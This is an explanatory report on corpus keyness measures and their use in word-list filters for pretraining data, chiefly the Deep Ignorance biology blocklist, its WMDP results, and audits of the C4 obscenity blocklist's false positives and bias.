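Tests that compare texts have trouble with rare words too. Among words with 20 to 50 occurrences, the rank-sum test failed the same check nearly half the time. Lijffijt and colleagues got better results from a bootstrap test, which repeatedly draws random samples of texts from each corpus, with repeats allowed, and counts how often the difference changes direction. They caution that the check is a little unfair to some tests, because a rare word can produce only a few distinct probabilities, which can't match the expected pattern exactly.

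Mildenberger found a similar problem in transcripts of the Irish parliament, where each debate has its own subject. About 40% of 193,170 different words differed enough in frequency between the 1990s and the 2000s to pass the 5% threshold for G². Mildenberger then randomly assigned the 1,844 transcripts to the two periods, 100 times. In most of these shuffles, far more than 5% of the words still passed, though the groups had no real difference. Some of the original 40% must therefore have passed only because of which debates happened to fall in each decade.

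A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. "Matilda" scores six times the Bonferroni threshold, which is about 23 for 35,000 words. The correction accounts for the number of tests but works only if each test is sound. Mildenberger also points out that clustering exaggerates the scores of some words much more than others, so no single threshold can be right for all of them.

### Counting texts instead of occurrences

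Dispersion is how evenly a word's occurrences are spread over the texts of a corpus. The crudest way to measure it is to count the texts that contain the word at least once. In *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, Egbert and Biber (2018) propose a simple remedy for uneven dispersion called text dispersion keyness, which applies the G² formula to these counts and ignores how often the word occurs within each text.

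Suppose the reference corpus has 5,000 texts:

| | Sailing texts (500) | Reference texts (5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| contain "halyard" | 80 | 20 |
| contain "simmer" | 1 | 25 |

The sailing corpus contains one eleventh of all the texts, so we would expect it to contain about 9 of the 100 texts with "halyard". It contains 80, which gives a G² of 299 when the texts without the word are included in the calculation. For "simmer", we would expect 2.4 texts and there is 1. The score for "simmer" falls from 431 to 1.1, and the word is now slightly more typical of the reference corpus.

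Egbert and Biber compared text dispersion keyness with four other measures for finding the characteristic words of online travel blogs. They judged each measure's word list by how widely the blogs used the words and how distinctive the words were, and concluded that their own measure was superior. According to Gries, two of the other measures were ordinary frequency-based ones that also required a word to occur in a minimum number of texts, and both did poorly. Users of WordSmith Tools' *KeyWords* can now switch on text dispersion keyness with a checkbox. Researchers have also compared document frequencies, the same kind of count, in biology papers.

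Sönning (2023) points out in *Evaluation of keyness metrics* that long texts are more likely than short ones to contain any given word, which is a drawback of comparing how many texts contain it. A word that occurs at random once per thousand words everywhere will appear in about 99% of 5,000-word papers but only 39% of 500-word web pages, so it would look typical of papers. Sönning thinks this difference in length does not systematically change the ranking of words, but it does make any fixed threshold hard to interpret.

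Counting only how many texts contain a word also discards information about how often it occurs in each. Sönning invented a word that occurred 130 times in ten study texts and 22 times in ten reference texts of the same length. It appeared in eight of the study texts and five of the reference texts. The rank-sum test, which uses the number of occurrences in each text, gave a probability of 0.022 that chance alone would produce such a difference. Text dispersion keyness gave 0.155, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Ordinary G² gave less than one in a quadrillion, which is implausibly low for a sample of twenty texts.

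### Combining frequency with dispersion

Gries welcomes the shift to texts but objects that a yes-or-no count is too coarse, because it treats one passing mention in a book the same as fifty in a short article. Gries's earlier measure of dispersion, deviation of proportions (DP), uses both the length of each text and the number of times the word occurs in it. For each text, the researcher subtracts the text's share of the corpus from its share of the word's occurrences, ignores any minus sign, adds up the results and halves the total. For a word that occurs in only one of four equally long texts, DP is (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.75. A perfectly even spread gives 0.

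Words with similar frequencies can be spread very differently across a corpus. In *Statistics in corpus linguistics*, Gries compares "council" and "nothing", which occur 4,387 and 4,159 times in the spoken part of the British National Corpus. "Council" appears in 292 files and has a DP of 0.72, while "nothing" appears in 652 files and has a DP of 0.28. In the Brown corpus, a million words of American English, "enormous" and "staining" both occur 37 times, but "enormous" appears in 36 of the 500 samples and "staining" in one.

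The 2021 method gives each word two scores, one for frequency and one for dispersion. Gries calculates both with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions departs from another. The frequency score compares the word's distribution between the two corpora with the sizes of the corpora. The sailing corpus has 80% of the halyards but only 9.1% of all the words, so the score is:

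D = 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.091) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.909) ≈ 2.07

This score is G² divided by the word's number of occurrences and by a constant, 2 ln 2 (431 / (2 × 150 × ln 2) ≈ 2.07). Common words therefore lose their advantage, but the bias towards rare words returns. Every occurrence of "baggywrinkle" is in the sailing corpus, so it scores log₂(1 / 0.091) ≈ 3.46, the highest score possible with these two corpora.

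To measure dispersion, Gries uses the same formula within each corpus to compare each text's share of the word's occurrences with its share of the corpus. If the cookbook makes up 2% of the sailing corpus, "simmer" has a divergence of log₂(1 / 0.02) ≈ 5.64, whereas an evenly spread word has 0. Gries rescales the results to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts the value for the study corpus from the value for the reference corpus. A word scores highest if it is evenly spread in the study corpus and clustered in the reference corpus.

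The two scores highlight different kinds of words. Gries compared 16 million words of academic writing from the British National Corpus with about 72 million words of other written English. The words that stood out for dispersion included "defined", "similarly", "factors" and "significance", which are useful in any discipline. Those that stood out for frequency included "colorectal", "antislavery" and "deixis", a linguist's term for words such as "here" and "now". Gries lets researchers decide which kind matters.

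Song lyrics are an extreme case of clustering because a chorus repeats the same words several times. *Keyness in song lyrics* compared German lyrics by individual artists with a reference corpus. Many of the words that were unusually frequent for an artist came from only a few songs, or even one. When the researchers added Gries's dispersion score, no word qualified as key, so a search for widely used words can find nothing if the words in the texts are clustered enough.

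Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, adds a third score. The measure now has these parts:

- Frequency is the logarithm of the word's count in the study corpus plus one, rescaled so that the most common word scores 1.
- Association is the divergence from the 2021 method. Gries rescales it so that a word found only in the study corpus scores 1, and makes it negative for words that are more typical of the reference corpus.
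- Dispersion is the word's evenness in the study corpus minus its evenness in the reference corpus.

Gries prefers to keep frequency, dispersion and association separate but offers several ways to combine them, such as dispersion + association × frequency. Multiplying by frequency reduces the influence of association for rare words. A researcher can also give any of the three more weight.

Gries tried the measure on the academic texts in the Brown corpus, with the rest of the corpus as the reference. Thousands of words tied for first place when ranked by association alone, including "optics", "torsion" and "gyro-stabilized". They occurred only in the academic texts, but Gries considered most of them too rare and specialised to be useful. The combined score put "results", "distribution" and "relatively" near the top. G² placed "staining" and "bronchial" among its top 50, even though each occurred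 in only one file.

### Shuffling whole texts

A permutation test can use any of these scores and changes only the way a researcher decides whether a score could be due to chance. The slips of paper in the earlier thought experiment each stood for one word. In Mildenberger's test, each slip stands for a whole text and records how often the word occurs in it and how long it is. The procedure is as follows:

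1. Calculate the word's score, such as its log ratio, from the real corpora.
2. Put all the texts from both corpora together, shuffle them, and deal them into two new corpora with the same numbers of texts as before.
3. Calculate the score again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times.
5. Count the shuffles in which the score was at least as high as the real one. Add 1 to this count and to the number of shuffles, then divide the first total by the second.

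The score for "simmer" depends almost entirely on where the cookbook lands. About one shuffle in eleven puts it among the 500 sailing texts, and the score is then about as high as the real one or higher. This gives a probability of about 0.09, which fails even the 5% threshold. "Halyard" appears in 100 texts, and a shuffle will practically never put 80 of them in the sailing corpus. The test therefore separates two words with identical counts, without assuming anything about how words cluster within a text.

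Shuffling requires a lot of computing. With 1,000 shuffles, the lowest possible probability is 1 in 1,001, which is much too high to remain significant after correcting for many tests. To apply the Bonferroni correction to all 193,170 words in the Irish transcripts, Mildenberger would need about 3.9 million shuffles. A shorter first run can rule out most words, so only the promising ones need the full number.

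The two corpora also have to contain comparable texts. If the texts in one are systematically longer or of a different type, randomly dealing the texts into two groups doesn't imitate what chance would have produced. For example, Mildenberger advises against using the test to compare writing with transcribed speech. Comparing scientific papers with web pages would have a similar problem.

### How the measures compare

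In *Exploring Measures of Distinctiveness*, Dudar and Schöch ran a controlled test of nine measures on artificial novels. They drew words at random from 320 French novels to make 320 new texts of 40,000 words each, which removed all the natural clusters, and cut these texts into 2,560 segments. They then inserted an invented word, controlling how often it appeared and in how many segments. They ran each setting 100 times and recorded the word's rank under each measure.

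In one experiment, a word occurred in only one segment of each corpus, 10 times in the reference corpus and between 10 and 2,000 times in the study corpus. When it occurred at least 40 times in the study corpus, G² ranked it first among all the words in the corpus, even though those occurrences were all in one segment. A simple ratio of rates ranked it first when it occurred at least 200 times.

In another, the word occurred 1,000 times in each corpus, all in one segment of the reference corpus but spread over a varying number of segments in the study corpus. The rank-sum test and two versions of Zeta, a measure based on how many segments contain a word, ranked the word first almost every time once it appeared in 100 study segments, ten times in each, and lower when it appeared in fewer. These measures avoid the error that G² makes with "simmer", but they also miss a word that occurs hundreds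 of times in only a few segments.

The linguist Sönning compared 32 measures on real texts by using them to find verbs typical of academic writing, with fiction as the reference corpus. Sönning divided a large collection of American English into 100 small studies, each with about 260 academic and 260 fiction texts, and ranked the same 700 verbs with every measure in each study. The right answers were the 223 of these verbs that appear on an established list of academic vocabulary. Coverage was the share of those 223 verbs that ranked in a measure's top 223, and reliability was how similar a measure's rankings were across studies. Both have a maximum of 1.

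| Measure | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-sum test | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Difference in the share of texts that contain the verb | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| G² | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The frequency part of Gries's 2021 method, used alone, had a coverage of 0.30, slightly below the 0.32 or so expected from choosing verbs at random. Text dispersion keyness did considerably worse than the plain difference in the share of texts containing a verb, although both use the same counts. The simplest measure of dispersion did at least as well as the more refined ones. Sönning suggests that counting only whether a verb appears in a text is less sensitive to small accidents in the data.

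These results partly depend on which words counted as right answers. The vocabulary list contains words chosen for wide use as well as frequency, and Sönning acknowledges that this may give an unfair advantage to measures that reward both. The test also covered one word class in one kind of writing, with texts of about 5,000 words. A different measure might have performed best on a list of technical terms from a single discipline.

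### Detail that only a few texts contain

Linguists designed these corrections to find the general vocabulary of a kind of text, but hazardous detail may occur in only a few documents. If only two papers out of thousands describe a technique, its special terms will hardly occur anywhere else, and any measure that favours evenly spread words will rank them lower. This is an inference from how the measures work, since none of the evaluations above used hazardous text. Gries's academic keywords and the artificial novels both support it, because in each case accounting for dispersion favoured general words over concentrated ones.

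Suppose one text in the sailing corpus explains how to splice wire rope and uses "marlinspike", the name of a splicing tool, 120 times. If no other sailing text uses the word, its counts could match those of "simmer" exactly. Someone looking for sailing knowledge would want to keep "marlinspike" and drop "simmer". No statistic based on these counts can tell the two words apart, though a person reading the list could do so in seconds.

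Permutation tests set a minimum number of texts in which a word must appear. With 500 sailing texts, 5,000 reference texts and a Bonferroni correction for 35,000 words, a word that never occurs in the reference corpus must appear in at least six sailing texts to pass, no matter how often each text repeats it.

The loss may be smaller in practice, because a filter can flag a document for a single listed word, and the text on splicing probably mentions halyards as well. This works only if the detailed documents share vocabulary with the rest of the study corpus and the shared words are not too common in harmless text.

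There is also good reason to distrust a term known from only one or two texts. If a word never occurs in a reference corpus of 10 million words, its true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per million, since a word with that rate would be absent from such a corpus about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would occur about 150,000 times in a training corpus of 500 billion words. A log ratio based on Hardie's 0.5 does not reflect this possibility.

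## How well has a contrastive word list found hazardous text in a real training corpus?

The keyness tests described so far only ranked words, but O'Brien and colleagues used a word list to decide which of 410 million web documents to exclude from a model's training. They then trained models with and without those documents. Their list of 6,178 terms found 98% of the targets in a labelled test set, and the model trained without the flagged documents scored no better than chance on one form of the WMDP biology exam. But most of the web documents the list flagged were probably not targets, and nobody has measured how many targets it missed among the web documents.

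### Choosing the terms

O'Brien and colleagues started from the two sets of biology papers that come with WMDP. The forget set supplied the targets, and the general biology papers served as the reference corpus. They set some papers aside for testing and built the list from 15,231 target papers. (The main text of their paper gives the figure as 24,453, the size of the whole forget set, but the appendix that describes the procedure has the smaller number.) The work had three steps:

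1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, extracted specialised scientific terms from each target paper. Its instructions were to leave out ordinary English words, words common to many sciences, and terms that the COVID-19 pandemic had made familiar.
2. The same model then took each term on its own and classified it as relevant to biological risk or not.
3. The researchers compared how many target papers and how many general biology papers contained each term, and dropped terms that were not typical enough of the targets. They tried several cut-offs on a validation set and settled on 0.4.

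The third step is very close to a dispersion-based keyness measure. Like Egbert and Biber's text dispersion keyness, it counts the texts that contain a word instead of the word's occurrences. The reference corpus comes from the same field as the study corpus, so the comparison removes words typical of scientific papers in general and many typical of biology in general.

Suppose the study corpus is 500 texts about sailing and the reference corpus is 2,000 texts about other boats:

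| Word | Sailing texts that contain it | Other boating texts that contain it | Sailing texts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "baggywrinkle" | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| "halyard" | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| "keel" | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| "water" | 450 | 1,800 | 20% |

Sailing texts make up a fifth of the total, so a word that is equally common in both corpora, such as "water", has a share of 20%. A cut-off of 40% would remove "water" and keep the other three words. The training papers in the study had nearly the same proportions, with 15,231 target papers and 59,041 others. A share of 40% therefore means that a term is about 2.6 times as common in the target papers as in the others, or a log ratio of about 1.4.

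Unlike text dispersion keyness, this ratio measures only effect size and has no significance test, so it tends to overrate rare words. "Baggywrinkle" gets the highest possible share from just two texts. O'Brien and colleagues printed a sample of terms that includes brand names of laboratory kits and what looks like a database serial number, and few papers are likely to contain either. Evert's conservative estimate would probably give such terms a score of 0.

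Rare terms cause fewer problems in a blocklist than in a ranking, because they occur too seldom to flag much text by mistake. Keeping them also preserves details that appear in only a few texts, which measures favouring evenly spread words tend to lose. The language model's check in the second step also helps with rare terms, because the model can use the words' meanings to tell "marlinspike" from "simmer", as a human reader would.

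### Two definitions of one ratio

O'Brien and colleagues describe their ratio in two ways that don't quite agree. They define it as the percentage of target papers that contain a term, divided by the number of general biology papers that contain it. At the end of the same paragraph, they say that target papers make up at least 40% of the occurrences of every term on the list, which is a share like the one in the table.

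The two definitions can give opposite results. "Keel" appears in 40% of the sailing texts and in 200 of the others, so the first definition gives 40 / 200 = 0.2, which is below the cut-off, while the second gives a share of 50%, which is above it. Because the first definition divides a percentage by a count, doubling the reference corpus would halve every score. It is also undefined for a term that appears in no general paper.

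Taken literally, it would also be extremely strict. With 15,231 target papers, a term would need to appear in about 61 times as many target papers as general ones. Several terms in the printed sample are routine in biology and would almost certainly have failed that test, so the researchers probably used the share. A third possibility is that they divided one count of papers by the other. A cut-off of 0.4 would then correspond to a share of only 29%, and the list would be more permissive than their explanation suggests.

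### Scores on labelled documents

The filter flags a document that contains two or more terms from the list. O'Brien and colleagues report its scores on two sets of labelled documents:

| Test set | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP papers and rewritten versions of them | 98.0% | 58.3% | 0.73 |
| The same, with labelled web documents added | 98.2% | 44.0% | 0.61 |

The precision in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The published counts imply that about 43% of the documents in this set were targets, so a filter that flagged everything would have had that precision and perfect recall. They also imply that the list flagged more than half of the non-target documents. Most of those were general biology papers or rewritten versions of them. Even with a cut-off chosen to separate target papers from general biology papers, the list often failed to distinguish them.

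The test set probably made this task easier than usual. Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, built the general biology set partly by leaving out papers that contained certain words connected with the exam's topics. They did not publish the words. The excluded papers are the harmless ones that a word list would be most likely to flag by mistake, so the list would probably have lower precision on an ordinary sample of biology papers. The exclusion also affects the choice of terms, because a word that appears in none of the set's general papers will look exclusive to the target papers, however often other biologists use it.

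The recall estimate also has problems, because the test papers come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms, and they are long. O'Brien and colleagues' token count for the forget set works out to more than 6,000 tokens per paper, about five times the average for their web documents. A longer text has more chances to contain two of the 6,178 terms.

The rewritten versions add little variety to the test. A smaller Llama model turned each target paper into an article, a lecture and an exam, but its instructions for articles and lectures were to keep all the technical terminology. A word list will recognise a lecture that keeps those terms, but the test doesn't measure how well the list would recognise a real lecture that explained the same procedure in plainer words.

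### The web documents in the second test

The second row of the table includes ordinary web pages, but it doesn't answer this objection because its recall score can't reflect web targets that the list misses. O'Brien and colleagues took those pages from documents that the blocklist had already flagged, then used Llama 3.3 70B to decide which were targets, so the list was certain to find all of them. Adding these 1,027 web targets raises recall from 98.0% to 98.2%, which is exactly the reported change.

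The labels are more useful for estimating precision. Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged web documents across the training, validation and test sets, and classified 8,538 of them (11%) as targets. If this sample is typical, almost nine in ten of the web documents that the list flagged were not targets. The true share of targets could be even lower, because Llama was instructed to count borderline documents as targets. The labels are also a language model's judgements, and nobody reports having checked them against an expert's.

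As with the sourdough filter, the difference between 58% and 11% comes mostly from base rates, since targets made up almost half of the first test set but are rare on the web.

### 410 million documents

In the pretraining corpus, the list flagged 8.42% of 409,935,485 documents, or about 34.5 million. If 11% of those were targets, the list flagged a little under 4 million targets and more than 30 million other documents, many of them harmless science or pandemic news.

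O'Brien and colleagues also trained a classifier, based on the small language model ModernBERT, to review the documents that the list had flagged. At its strictest setting, it confirmed about 3.9 million of them, or 0.94% of the corpus. This is consistent with the previous figure but isn't independent evidence, because the classifier was trained partly on the same Llama labels.

The list did not flag the other 91.58% of the corpus, so its false alarm rate on the web must be below 9%, compared with more than half on the labelled papers. Most web pages have nothing to do with biology, and few contain two specialised biological terms. The list is good at separating biology from other subjects but much worse at separating hazardous biology from other biology, as expected of a method that detects a document's subject.

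Filtering with the word list also takes very little computation. Looking up terms needs only ordinary processors, and a document with fewer than two of the terms can go straight into training. The most elaborate version of the pipeline, including the labelling, the rewritten papers and the classifier, added 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model.

The researchers preferred to remove too much text rather than too little, and they removed about a twelfth of the corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) made a similar trade-off when it used a handwritten blocklist to find text about misbehaving AI. The list had to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data.

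Nobody knows how many of the 375 million cleared documents were targets. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. If one cleared document in a thousand were a target, the list would have missed 375,000, about a tenth as many as it seems to have found. O'Brien and colleagues infer that recall must have been high enough, because the retrained models' exam scores would not have fallen so far unless the flagged documents had included most of the relevant knowledge.

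### Models trained without the flagged text

The researchers trained each model in two stages. The first used 500 billion tokens of web text. The second, called annealing, used 50 billion tokens, half of them from new web pages and the rest from scientific papers, Wikipedia, and collections of questions and instructions. The researchers included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for a filter to make a visible difference.

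In each stage they used either the blocklist alone, which removed every flagged document, or the blocklist followed by the classifier, which restored some of them. They trained models with all four combinations and one model with no filter. "Robust" in the table is the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and "cloze" is the version that scores each answer separately. Random guessing scores 25% on both. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 school, university and professional subjects.

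| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Robust | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

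With the blocklist alone, the cloze score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about what guessing would give. This is the best evidence that the flagged documents included much of the text that had enabled the model's answers.

The differences among the four filtered models are too small to interpret. Chance variation alone can move a score by about 2.6 points in either direction on the 1,076 cloze questions, and by about 3.2 on the 868 robust questions. Each row also comes from a single training run. O'Brien and colleagues paid for all their pretraining from a $476,000 computing contract, and repeating every run would have multiplied the cost. These scores are therefore not enough to tell whether the classifier let some relevant biology back in.

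### Why the robust score stayed above chance

On the robust questions, the blocklist lowered the score from 43.0% to 35.4%, less than half of the way to 25%. Perhaps the blocklist-only model still knew some of the biology and could use it only when it saw the options side by side. It may also have used shortcuts that the researchers had failed to remove from the exam. Such shortcuts can help a model a lot, since the blocklist-only model still got 49% right on the questions that the researchers had already identified as vulnerable to them.

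O'Brien and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation, that filtered models scored low because the filter had removed the multiple-choice exercises from which a model learns how to take such an exam. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had also filtered. Both models improved by about 2 points on the robust questions, so the gap between them hardly changed.

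Another of their experiments suggests that the exam may measure something besides knowledge of facts. They had a language model rewrite the forget papers with false information, expecting training on these versions to lower scores further. Instead, it often raised the scores of filtered models. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the field's language to exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, part of the drop in scores after filtering may come from losing that familiarity. The cloze form is less vulnerable to this problem than the multiple-choice form, but it isn't immune, because a model that has seen little biology will judge the probability of biological phrases badly whether or not it once knew the answer.

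### The effect on general knowledge

The blocklist-only model scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU than the unfiltered one. Some of the loss may be concentrated in MMLU's biological and medical subjects. When the classifier reviewed the annealing documents, MMLU was almost unchanged at 44.8%. In that run, however, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved, to keep the proportion of science about the same. The extra harmless science may explain the higher score just as well as the classifier's greater precision.

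The averages of the general tests are weaker evidence because they include LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the filtered models scored from 47% to 54%. O'Brien and colleagues also report two LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered model, 47.1% in one table and 51.9% in another. Without LAMBADA, the averages of all five models are within one point of each other. The general scores are good evidence that filtering didn't do the models much harm, but they don't show that it improved them.

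### Which of the flagged documents mattered

Removing 34.5 million documents together can't show which of them the model learned its biology from, but the results of filtering the annealing data give some indication. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of the documents in that data, and the classifier restored nearly half of them. Models trained with this filtering still scored close to chance on the cloze questions, so they probably learned little of what the exam tests from the restored documents.

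O'Brien and colleagues also further trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on the 80,000 removed annealing documents that the classifier had scored highest. They trained other copies of the two models on the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. The papers raised the exam scores more, especially in the cloze form, partly because the exam's writers had used some of those papers to write the questions. But the result also suggests that even the highest-scoring documents contained less relevant knowledge per token than the papers that supplied the word list.

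The researchers could have tested this more directly with another model they trained and released. For that model, they used the classifier at its strictest setting, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. If it had scored as low as the others, that would have shown that almost all of the remaining flagged text was irrelevant to the exam. They did not report its scores alongside those of the other models.

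O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for this subject because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. They contrast this knowledge with toxic language, which requires no precise facts. They also tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. That filtering gave little protection against further training and made the models easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Their explanation is plausible, but a blocklist that removes a twelfth of the corpus does little to test it.

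### How much credit belongs to the word statistics

Comparing document frequencies was only the last of three steps in building the list. Llama first proposed every term and then checked it, using knowledge that word counts don't contain. O'Brien and colleagues did not report results for a list made from counts alone, or for Llama's list without the ratio. The experiment therefore shows that a word list can find much of the relevant text, but not whether keyness statistics alone could have produced an equally good list.

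The labelled examples also limit the list. Nearly all of them are scientific papers, so the list contains the vocabulary researchers use with one another. Text that conveys the same knowledge in everyday language, slang or another language could pass the filter without matching two terms. WMDP can't reveal much of what the filter misses in this way, because its questions come from the same scientific literature.

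The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge for filtering to remove. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training once it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio exam. Its cloze score of 36.3% was only 11 points above chance, while Tulu-3 8B, an open model of similar size with much more training, scored 49.8%. A model that learns more from each document might also learn more from the target documents that the list missed.

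Filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one after further training on the WMDP papers. But Glarou and Jaggi, using medicine as a stand-in, found that undoing filtering took little retraining in absolute terms.

Even perfect filtering would leave a model able to use facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of forget-set papers. They report that the filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model's score when given the right abstract. The list had found text that supplied facts, but a model learns to understand and apply such facts from the rest of the corpus, which a list of biological terms will not find.

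In autumn 2026, the study's first author worried that the paper had given "a too rosy picture" of filtering (O'Brien, 2026). The paper had argued that search tools already give an attacker the same information without a model's help. O'Brien now thinks that argument reflected the chatbots of 2025 and expects even aggressive filtering to stop being enough as models become more capable.

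## How much harmless text do word lists flag, and at what cost?

The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist flagged about 69% of the non-target documents in the larger of its two labelled test sets, as calculated from its recall and precision. O'Brien and colleagues used 10,809 target documents and 19,521 others in that set. Recall was 98.2%, so the list caught about 10,600 targets. Precision was 44.0%, so it flagged about 24,100 documents in total, of which about 13,500 were not targets.

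This figure makes the list look worse than it is, because all 6,637 harmless web pages came from documents that it had already flagged. They suit the classifier, which only has to review flagged documents, but they inflate the list's own error rate:

| Documents in the test set | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10,809 | about 10,616 | 98% |
| Other papers and rewritten versions | 12,884 | about 6,860 | 53% |
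| Other web pages | 6,637 | 6,637 | 100% |

From a random selection of 6,637 harmless web pages, the list would probably have flagged about 500, and its precision on the whole set would have been about 59%. The 53% in the second row may make the list look better than it is, because the non-targets also included some texts on cybersecurity, physics, economics and law, which a list of biological terms should rarely flag. Its error rate on biology papers alone was probably higher.

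### From the test set to the whole corpus

At its strictest threshold, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier confirmed 0.94% of the pretraining corpus, about a ninth of the 8.42% that the list had flagged. This does not necessarily mean that the list's precision on the web is 11%.

But the classifier makes mistakes too. It confirms some harmless documents and rejects some targets, and the two kinds of error push the estimate in opposite directions:

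true precision of the list = share confirmed × classifier's precision / classifier's recall

Here, the classifier's precision and recall refer only to flagged documents. If 80% of the documents it confirms are targets, but it finds only half of the flagged targets, the list's true precision is 11.2% × 0.8 / 0.5, or about 18%. If 60% of the confirmed documents are targets and the classifier finds 90% of the flagged targets, the list's true precision is about 7%. These figures are only illustrations, because O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the classifier's precision or recall on the real corpus.

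The classifier's threshold matters even more. In the annealing data, the classifier confirmed 22% of the flagged documents at a threshold of 0.5 and 53% at 0.0105, which the researchers used for most of their filtered models to remove more text. The list and the documents were the same in both cases, so at least one of these percentages must be far from the list's true precision.

Still, no plausible correction makes the list precise. O'Brien and colleagues themselves write that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates".

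### Why harmless documents match

Some words have more than one meaning, as "virus" does in medicine and computing. Requiring two listed terms, as O'Brien and colleagues did, only partly helps, because ambiguous words can appear together. A list of sailing terms that included "sheet" and "bow" would flag a shop's page advertising sheet music and a violin bow. Multi-word phrases can also be ambiguous. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran a published list of hateful terms over ordinary web text, and "married to" was one of the five most frequent matches.

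Word lists also flag harmless text because hazardous subjects share vocabulary with the rest of their fields. The printed sample of the *Deep Ignorance* terms includes routine laboratory techniques, common reagents, parts of the immune system and the name of a whole discipline, the analysis of biological data with computers. A paper on cancer or transplant surgery can easily contain two of them. The *Alignment Pretraining* blocklist for text about misbehaving AI had a similar problem, as it mainly caught documents about science, software, ecology, the military and government.

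Word lists also flag texts that mention a subject without teaching it, such as a newspaper story about the queue outside a bakery. During the pandemic, writers on almost every subject used some medical vocabulary, and O'Brien and colleagues name discussion of COVID-19 as a common source of false positives.

Their appendix prints twelve randomly chosen documents that the filter removed from the annealing data, two from each of six sources. One is a news report about oil prices that mentions a new coronavirus variant because traders feared it would reduce demand. Another is an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament cancelled in 2020. The others include a programmer's question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering and a set of English-to-French translation exercises, one of which is about monitoring droughts. The researchers trained the classifier only on English,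 and they suspect this is why translation exercises caused errors.

These four documents contain little or no biology, yet both the list and the classifier flagged them. The blocklist alone would have removed them and many others. But twelve documents are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the classifier was using its very low threshold.

The errors also varied by source. Most of the removed annealing documents came from a collection of scientific papers and from the general web, where the classifier usually agreed with the list. The classifier often disagreed with the list on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the researchers judged most of the documents flagged there harmless. A single precision figure for a mixed corpus therefore doesn't show the large differences between its parts.

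### The C4 blocklist

The best-documented case of a word list that removed too much is older and concerns offensive language. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that developers used to train several large models. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

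*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but these contained 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the others about 430. Because long documents are more likely to match, a list can remove a much larger share of the text than of the documents. The same should be true of the *Deep Ignorance* list, whose 8.42% is also a share of documents.

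To find out what the list had removed, the researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 discarded documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The other 69% of documents were not all mistakes, since C4's makers also wanted to remove hateful and other offensive language. The audit also grouped documents automatically instead of judging each one.

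Using software that guesses a text's dialect, Dodge and colleagues estimated that the list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, so its guesses about longer web pages are less certain. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore text the list was meant to catch, but many were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text.

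### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Later audits confirm the pattern. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the C4 list to newer web text and found that it removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. But part of the gap reflects the list's purpose, since the women whose mentions the filters in their study removed most often were pornographic actors.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the C4 list, a list of slurs and two classifiers in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Among sentences that at least one of the four had flagged, the C4 list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers chose extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure isn't the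 filters' error rate in normal use. The students agreed with each other only moderately.

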